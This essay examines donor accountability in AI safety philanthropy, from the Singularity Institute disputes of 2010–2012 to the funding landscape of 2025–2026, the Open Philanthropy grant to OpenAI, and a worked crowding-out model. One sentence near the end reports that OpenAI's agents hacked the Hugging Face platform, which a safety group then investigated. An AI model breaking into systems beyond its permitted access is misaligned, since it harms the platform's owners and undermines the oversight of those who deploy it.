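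It is also unclear whether the alternatives were better. Muehlhauser accepted that the Oxford institute was more productive and had more academic credibility, which made it the obvious alternative, but he argued that his own group could do things a university could not, such as attracting mathematicians with online fiction. Karnofsky compared the Singularity Institute with every organisation that asks for donations, while Muehlhauser compared it only with others that worked on AI risk. A donor might accept all the facts about the Singularity Institute and still side with either of them.

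The size premise depends mostly on how much credit the institute deserves for people like Tallinn. If he would have become interested in AI risk a year or two later anyway, the institute's contribution was small. Otherwise, persuading this one donor may have been worth more than everything the institute spent before 2012.

The later growth of the field cannot settle this dispute. Machine learning improved rapidly after 2012, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book about the dangers of advanced AI. Both would have brought money and people to the cause whatever the Singularity Institute did. We also know about this dispute partly because the cause became important. There may have been similar disputes over groups whose causes never became important, and donors who waited for something better may have been right more often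 in those cases.

The case also does not show that withholding money works. Sinick and Karnofsky criticised the institute in 2010 and early 2011, and the main reforms came after Muehlhauser joined in September 2011, so criticism may have helped. But by Muehlhauser's account, the institute had more money during the reforms than before. If the critics influenced it, they probably did so by persuading or embarrassing its staff, since its total income was not falling.

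### When withholding works

A charity can respond to a donor who withholds money only if it notices the loss and knows the reason. A supporter who quietly stops giving 50 dollars a month might have lost a job, so the donor has to state the reason and say what would change the decision. Karnofsky did this unusually well. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and Muehlhauser sent him about 14,000.

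The amount withheld must also matter to the charity. If the Singularity Institute was raising $600,000 a year, a $2,000 donation was 0.3 per cent of its income. Karnofsky had far more leverage, because many donors might follow his advice. But withholding would have put no financial pressure on the institute if another donor, such as Thiel, had filled the gap.

Saving the money also has a drawback if the work is worth more when done early. Suppose a dollar given to the existing group now does 1 unit of good, and a future group would do 4 units with it. The future group has a fixed chance of appearing each year, and the good a dollar can do falls by a fixed percentage each year, after allowing for investment returns. The table shows the expected good from each dollar saved until the better group appears. Waiting is better than giving now if the figure is above 1.

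| Chance each year that the better group appears | Value falls 5% a year | Value falls 10% a year | Value falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked Karnofsky what a good enough organisation would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if many of the institute's donors saved their money instead. These questions are much the same as the left-hand column, and anyone who recommends waiting should be able to answer them.

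The chance of a better group appearing also depends on what donors do. A large fund set aside for the cause might encourage someone to start a group, which is a good reason to advertise the fund. But donors who wait rely on others to keep the field going. If every donor had waited from 2005 onwards, the conference Tallinn valued might not have happened, and there might have been fewer people able to found a group.

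With hindsight, waiting would have given donors more choice but probably less influence. A gift of $1,000 was about 0.2 per cent of the Singularity Institute's annual spending in 2011. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to the new centre at Berkeley, in addition to its grant to MIRI. A gift of $1,000 was less than 0.02 per cent of those two grants combined. These percentages are only a rough guide to the value of a gift, because an extra $1,000 could still have been very useful to a small group that large funders had overlooked.

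### Attaching conditions

A conditional gift gives the charity an incentive to change. In 2010, Sinick promised to give the institute $2,000 after one year if GiveWell had by then awarded it two stars for donors interested in existential risk. The institute's representative welcomed the idea but said that neither GiveWell nor the institute knew how to evaluate groups of this kind objectively. Sinick said he would consider other criteria.

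The exchange shows that a good condition for funding is one the charity can meet by its own efforts and someone else can check. Meeting it should also be worthwhile in itself, because charities adjust their behaviour to whatever donors reward, as Mayo found with star ratings. An annual audit by an outside accountant would qualify. So would a research plan with dates, followed by a public account of what the group had and had not finished.

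Conditions work badly when the donor misunderstands the work. Karnofsky suggested that the institute prove itself by developing products such as speech recognition or translation software. Its staff replied that publishing general insights into how to build AI could speed up the systems they feared. Karnofsky doubted that this danger outweighed the benefits. But if the staff were right, meeting the condition would have harmed the cause even though it made the organisation more accountable.

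One commenter proposed holding donations in escrow. The institute would publish a detailed plan and say how it would check after three months that it was still working on the right problem. Donors would pay into a fund that returned their money if the institute missed its target. Someone who doubted the institute's competence could then support its plan without trusting the institute. This suits a project that can show progress within months, but not basic research that may take ten years.

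A charity can also defeat a donor's condition by shifting its other money. Muehlhauser invited donors to earmark gifts for an audit and promised to honour the earmarks. If the institute had planned to spend $10,000 on an audit anyway, an earmarked gift of $10,000 would have freed the same amount for something else. Earmarking changes what a charity does only when it pays for something the charity would not otherwise have bought.

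### Funding a rival

Giving to a better group avoids the harm of delay, and it helps the cause even if the weak group never notices. But it requires a better group that can use more money. The Oxford institute was one option in 2010, and a critic of Sinick's post suggested it. Yudkowsky himself told donors who doubted his ability to pick good research problems that they should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality instead.

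A new group needs researchers as well as money, and Muehlhauser said that very few people could do this research. If a new group hired five researchers from the existing one, the donor would have paid for another office and another director without adding a single researcher. The cause would gain only if the five did better work under new management. A new group adds more when it can recruit people who would never have joined the existing one. An academic centre at Berkeley, for example, could hope to attract researchers who wanted university posts and might have considered the Singularity Institute eccentric.

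A second group also gives donors something to compare the first one with. When only one group works on a problem, nobody knows whether slow progress is due to the group or to the problem's difficulty. If a second group makes faster progress on the same problem with similar resources, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation for the first group's slow progress.

### Paying for evaluation

Most individual donors cannot afford to find out whether technical research is any good, but several donors together might. Suppose that an evaluation costs $25,000 and has a one-in-five chance of identifying another organisation that would do twice as much good with the money. If it doesn't find one, the donors give to the original organisation. On average, the money left after the evaluation does 1.2 times as much good as it would have done at the original organisation, so the evaluation breaks even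 when the donors have $150,000 between them. With $500,000, they would gain the equivalent of an extra $70,000 in donations.

These benefits depend on donors who will act on the answer, and on evaluators who understand the work and do not depend on the group for their jobs or reputation. Such evaluators are hard to find in a cause with a dozen specialists who all know one another. Evaluators may also disagree about questions that no report can resolve. Much of Karnofsky's dispute with the institute was about what kind of AI people would build, which neither side could test in 2012.

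Even so, evaluation has an advantage over withholding, because it can show that the sceptics were too harsh. A donor who withholds money learns nothing new unless the charity responds. The outside review in 2017 gave Open Philanthropy a reason to increase its support for a group whose research it had doubted a year earlier.

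## AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026

A donor who gave up on the Singularity Institute in 2012 had few other places to send money for the same cause. By 2026, a single funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in one year to AI safety, meaning the research, policy work and training intended to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. The field now has dozens of groups that might compete with one another, so it is a better test of the four premises than the dispute of 2010 to 2012.

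### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million.

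The table gives figures from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors. Many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Source of money or type of funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
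| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | Open donation platform | 6 | 6 | 1 |

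The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 74 per cent of the table's total in 2025 and would supply 56 per cent in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who once supported the Singularity Institute. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, counted $34.33 million in grants from the fund that year, about $29 million of it for AI. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

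Small projects used to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds, which hosted it, has launched a successor called the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. Governments also pay for some research. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research in July 2025.

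The OpenAI Foundation is new to this work and hard to classify. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, describes it as the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Only part of the last category is AI safety, so the $250 million in the table is a rough guess. Almost none of the foundation's earlier giving went to AI safety. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million of an initial $50 million went to 208 American community organisations.

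### How much AI wealth may arrive

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The listing matters to charities because, according to Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders had already pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches staff donations unusually generously.

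Much of this money cannot arrive immediately. Most existing Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Staff could therefore begin giving in late 2026, while the founders' largest gifts may have to wait until late 2027.

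Ransohoff estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy of all kinds. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely on those numbers because of how earlier pledges turned out. Two donor advisers likewise wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through has been underwhelming on the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate most of their fortunes.

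Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* makes the objection more precise. In earlier periods of concentrated wealth, rich people gave away about 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year, whereas Ransohoff's estimates imply around 10 per cent. At the historical rate, her range would fall to between $3.7 billion and $15 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain between $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion a year, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion that the funders in the table already expect to give in 2026. At Ransohoff's rate, it would gain between $3.7 billion and $10 billion. Grantees planning for the inflow could therefore see anything from a modest increase to several times their present income.

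### What growth depends on

Casual donors who never ask for results are a small part of this field. A group that wants to grow usually has to persuade professional grantmakers, who can refuse to renew its grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post, Coefficient's staff say they have watched the effects of their grants for over a decade, with access to private information about grantees. When they renew grants, they focus on expanding the best performers.

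These renewals can be very large. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than 2.6 times as much per year as Coefficient gave it over the previous four. Redwood Research, a technical research group, received over $70 million for two years. Grants of this size are a good way to reward good work if Coefficient's staff judge well, but if they judge badly, a weak group can grow faster than it could on small donations.

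Coefficient has also made its checks quicker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for the institute he founded to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant was $160 million, equal to 46 per cent of what Coefficient committed to the whole field in 2025. Neither organisation had results to report, so Coefficient relied on the founders' records and plans.

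Although Coefficient approves some grants quickly, it expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones. Its announcement doesn't include a refusal rate or the number of grants it has ended early, so outsiders know that grantees can be penalised for failure but not how often this happens.

Independent checks on the funders are scarcer. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its researchers assess grantmakers and send donors' money to the ones they trust. In 2026 they approached eight grantmakers working on global catastrophic risks, and only a nuclear weapons fund was available and ready. The two funds they had previously relied on were closing. Giving What We Can decided that from October 2026 it would hold much of the money it receives until it finishes new evaluations in early 2027. Most of the eight were not ready, which is weaker evidence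 of poor accountability than a refusal to be evaluated would be, and the Transformative AI Fund has already agreed to an evaluation once it has a track record.

The old Long-Term Future Fund was more open at some times than at others. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair wrote that the wider community knew little about how it was operating, and she published the post partly to correct that. The successor fund promises quarterly reports and asks donors to judge it by them.

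When the LTFF closed, its outgoing lead and his colleagues also made the unusual decision to retire its name. He explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. Under the growth premise, organisations do the opposite and keep raising money on their name regardless of what happens to their work.

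The idea that poorly accountable organisations crowd out better ones does not fit AI safety well, because grantmakers control most of the money and at least some of them look at results. A more plausible version is that a group can become very large by impressing one hurried funder, before anyone outside has examined it.

### What is scarce

Coefficient Giving says it is limited more by staff time than by money. In spring 2026 it was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and other senior staff for its work on AI and other catastrophic risks. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that if it hired one fewer, this money would usually sit in an account for another year.

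The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He replied that he could immediately name five groups that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to help distribute millions of dollars, and he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

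A team leader at Coefficient gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- It may want funders other than Coefficient, and their money is harder to get.
- Its next project may be useful but less valuable than Coefficient's other options.
- It may have found a use for more money only after Coefficient last looked.
- It may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do.

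The last two support Coefficient's claim, but the first two describe shortages of other funders' money and of good enough projects. He also said that the new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding someone to start it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

Other funders describe the shortage differently. The outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that evaluators' hours are the main limit on spending billions well. He worries more about whether people notice important ideas that others have underrated, and he thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability. EA Funds considers organisations and founders to run them the scarce resource. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient team leader wanted to hire recruiters to search for such founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

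These statements deserve some caution, because funders tend to report shortages that support their own hiring or fundraising. Coefficient was hiring grantmakers when it said grantmakers were scarce, and EA Funds was raising money for start-ups when it said there were too few organisations. But all the funders agree that money is not the main constraint for a strong group that Coefficient wants to fund, and none had an obvious motive to say this.

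If they are right, a weak group's grant takes very little money from such a rival, and the claim that the two compete has to rest on people and attention. Even a failed application uses some of both. If a grantmaker directs $30 million over 48 working weeks, or $625,000 a week, spending two weeks investigating a weak group would delay $1.25 million of other grants. If the delay lasts a year and a dollar does 20 per cent less good by then, the cause loses the equivalent of $250,000, whether or not the group gets its grant.

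Senior researchers may be even harder to replace. Irving had been chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the net benefit of putting him in charge of Resolution is what he achieves there plus what his successor achieves at the institute, minus what he would have achieved had he stayed. Coefficient is also encouraging its grantees to pay more to compete for talent. Higher pay helps the cause if it draws engineers out of AI companies, but if it mostly draws them from smaller safety groups that cannot match it, those groups lose staff much as Ugandan villages lost their health volunteers.

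Funding is still scarce in some parts of the field. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders do not make grants of that size. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead found that grants to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy created legal difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund. Groups doing such work have fewer places to apply, so funding a weak group is more likely to leave another without money.

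The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced pledges to match outside donations to particular groups. Such pledges can also crowd out another applicant if the funder takes the matching money from what it would have given that applicant.

A large inflow would ease these money shortages but worsen the other shortages. A hundred new donors can double the field's income within a year, but the supply of people who have managed a research team for ten years can't grow that fast. A weak group would then do most of its damage by hiring managers, taking up grantmakers' time or persuading a promising founder to join it. The inflow would also give weak groups more chances to grow, because there are already too few people advising donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a handful of advisers trying to guide dozens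 of philanthropists.

### Why it is hard to say which group is better

Funders in this field disagree about what work would help, as well as about which organisations do it well. Tallinn wants to support limits on AI, such as liability laws, off-switches and caps on the speed of development. Schmidt Sciences pays for safety research, but most of its wider AI programme concerns beneficial uses and faster progress. A group that campaigns for a pause in AI development might look excellent to one funder and harmful to another, even if both agreed on everything it had achieved, because they would disagree about whether b in the formula is positive.

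Even research that both funders value is difficult to rank, because most of it fails. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, and a few very successful ones to justify the rest. This is a sensible way to support new ideas, but it makes quality slow to measure. If one fund's grants succeeded 5 per cent of the time and another's 10 per cent, an observer would need about 430 grants from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025, so at that pace the comparison would take almost five years. If the better fund's success rate were 7.5 per cent, the observer would need about 1,470 grants from each, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund made in its whole existence. Both figures assume agreement on what counts as a success.

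A single organisation produces much less evidence than a fund. A group that studies how to detect deception in AI models may publish four papers a year, and other researchers may need several years to find out whether its methods work on newer models. A policy group's best work may be a private conversation that persuades an official to drop a bad clause, but the official has reasons not to mention the conversation and the group has reasons to exaggerate its effect.

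Experienced evaluators also reach different conclusions about the same groups. Coefficient's team leader said that private information had made him pessimistic about some groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, and wondered whether its evaluators would have chosen them if they had had more time. One commenter suggested that Coefficient share what it knew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method allows for disagreement. In the version that Lightcone Commons now uses, evaluators rank projects separately, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders can therefore act without settling who is right, but a group's total grant may not show that some people think it outstanding while others would give it nothing.

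The groups still differ in quality. Coefficient's staff and the researchers who use the groups' work may know which of two research teams is better. But an outside donor usually learns only that one team has a grant, which depends partly on the team's quality and partly on whether the funder had time to investigate it.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence over OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, by helping it grow. It recommended a $30 million grant, spread evenly over three years. Under the terms described in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), its executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

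Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably be useful on its own, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk, if someone built very powerful AI within 20 years. Having a say inside such a company might help the funder encourage research on safety and on future policy problems, and would also teach it about the industry.

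The grant drew criticism almost immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suggested that OpenAI was mainly gaining the apparent endorsement of a respected funder worried about AI risk. Later critics have argued that the money also helped OpenAI advance AI faster, leaving less time to make it safe.

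Defenders reply that OpenAI already had wealthy backers, and would probably have raised the same money from them or started its profit-making company sooner. If OpenAI could easily have raised 90 per cent of the grant elsewhere, the grant added only $3 million to what it could spend. Critics answer that nobody trades a board seat for money they could easily get elsewhere. But young organisations often offer seats to major backers they want as allies, so the seat alone does not show that OpenAI was short of cash.

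Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of its grant to OpenAI partly because OpenAI had other significant sources of money and would not depend on it. This also limited Open Philanthropy's leverage, since OpenAI could survive without the grant. The less difference the money made, the more the grant's value depends on Karnofsky's board seat. That one seat gave him information and a vote, but the other directors could outvote him.

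Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Toner then left the board. Directors concerned about oversight had been able to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last against employees and investors.

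Open Philanthropy had planned an informal review each year, and a deeper one after three years, of whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI. It does not seem to have published either. Some people familiar with the grant say that the board seat led to improvements that confidentiality prevents anyone from describing. That may be true, but outsiders cannot assess the improvements without knowing what they were. A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post thought the grant looked terrible in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

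The dispute is mostly about whether each dollar OpenAI spends does good or harm (the sign of a). Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous can condemn the grant without showing that it took money from any other group. The grant may have drawn attention away from other groups by making OpenAI look like the safe choice for worried researchers, as Hoffman's argument implies, but nobody has measured this. It may also have had the opposite effect, since Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, later left and co-founded a rival.

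### Funders, friends and companies

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Amodei and another adviser, Paul Christiano, both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Close ties remain common in the field. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Singularity Institute, now recommends grants at Coefficient. MATS trains new AI safety researchers, and according to its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows in its programme help lead grant investigations at Coefficient. EA Funds reported in an earlier update that the chairs of two of its funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, which provided much of those funds' budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

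Such ties help a funder learn things an annual report would leave out, such as that a team's best researcher is about to resign. They also make it awkward to end a grant, and make it harder for an unknown founder to get started than for a grantmaker's former colleague. Disclosing the ties lets others look for bias, but it does not provide a second opinion. Praise from several people who work together is therefore weaker evidence for a donor than praise from the same number of people who do not know each other.

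The same applies to praise from one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. This was roughly a fifth of its giving across all causes. Having more donors diversifies the sources of money, but a mistake in Coefficient's advice still affects every donor who follows it. Longview's growth and the new OpenAI money may do more to spread decisions across funders, provided that their staff do not simply copy Coefficient's list.

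Funders who expect rapid AI progress have more reason to give soon. Coefficient argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field becomes large enough in time. This urgency weakens the case for saving money until a better group appears, and for slow investigations that would help stop a weak group from growing. Giving What We Can has chosen to wait anyway, because it believes a less informed grant now would serve its donors worse.

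If AI progress is slower, the field will have accepted weaker checks for little gain, and a badly chosen organisation might employ scarce people for ten years. A funder can limit this risk by paying quickly for the first year and reviewing the group properly before renewal, so that a mistake costs one year of funding instead of three. This works only if the review happens, and Coefficient already has renewals waiting for staff.

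Money from AI companies creates a different kind of conflict. Ransohoff valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May 2026. A 1 per cent fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $2.2 billion, almost nine times the bulletin's forecast of its AI safety giving that year. A group that tests OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities might therefore hesitate to take the foundation's money, or to publish after taking it. This does not show that the foundation has pressed any grantee to stay quiet.

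Gifts from Anthropic's staff raise a similar concern as long as most of their wealth is in Anthropic shares. Those who sell their shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere have less to lose from criticism of the company. Staff also have different opinions, so a group that offended one donor might still get money from another. But a group whose recruits and donors all come from one company may adopt that company's outlook even if nobody pressures it to.

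Crowding-out depends on whether groups that accept company money outgrow those that refuse it. Suppose two groups test AI models, and only one takes grants from the companies it tests. That group can pay its staff $100,000 more and hires three of its rival's six researchers. Total spending on testing has risen, but the group freer to publish bad news has lost half its researchers. Funders without a stake in the companies can prevent this by paying for independent work. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Coefficient has since praised that work and increased Redwood's funding.

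### A hypothetical grant

Suppose a donor is considering giving $1 million to a hypothetical group that studies how to detect deception in AI models. The group has 12 staff, publishes occasional papers and has never had an outside review. Let a, the good this group does with a dollar, equal 1. The donor must then guess the later income per dollar (g), the displacement share (s) and how many times as good the better group is (b).

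| Input | Low | Middle | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | The lottery grants and Scott's gifts suggest 0 to 0.64, but Coefficient's renewals can be much larger |
| s | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rivals in the same sector lost 13 to 16 per cent in one model, and a small field could be worse or, if money is plentiful, better |
| b | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | Evaluators disagree, and few donors could justify a larger advantage in research |

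With the middle values, the net effect per dollar is 1 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 1.4, so the gift produces 1.4 million units of good for the cause. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Net effect at its low value (million units) | Net effect at its high value (million units) |
|---|---|---|
| g | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| s | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| b | 1.7 | 0.0 |

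The gift does harm only if at least two values are unfavourable, although a group ten times as good is enough on its own to bring it to the break-even point. If s is 0.5 and b is 10, the cause loses 3 million units, and if g is also 3, it loses 11 million. Of the 27 combinations of low, middle and high values, five do harm and one breaks even. The combinations are not equally likely, so the probability of harm is not simply 5 in 27, and a donor who knew of an outstanding rival short of money should give the harmful ones much more weight.

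The donor may still do more good by giving the $1 million directly to the better group. With the middle values, that would do 3 million units of good, even if the group raised nothing further. With b at 1.5, it would do 1.5 million, slightly less than the 1.7 million from giving to the weaker group. So the donor needs to know b fairly well even to defend the mild claim that the money would do more good elsewhere.

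These calculations assume that money is the scarce resource, but funders say it often isn't. If the better group has enough money but cannot find researchers, losing $200,000 of income does it no harm, and the danger is that the weaker group hires people the better group needs. With g at 1, the gift and the later income come to $2 million, enough to employ eight researchers for a year at $250,000 each. Together they do 2 million units of good, or 250,000 each, whereas each would have done 750,000 at the better group.

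If each researcher hired away leaves a post empty for a year, and the better group has no other good use for the salary, the gift does harm if at least three of the eight would otherwise have worked there. If the better group can find replacements who are 60 per cent as productive, the loss per researcher is only 300,000 units, and the gift does harm only if at least seven of the eight would have gone there. The donor could learn more about how many would have gone there than about s by asking the group's recent recruits which other jobs they had turned down.
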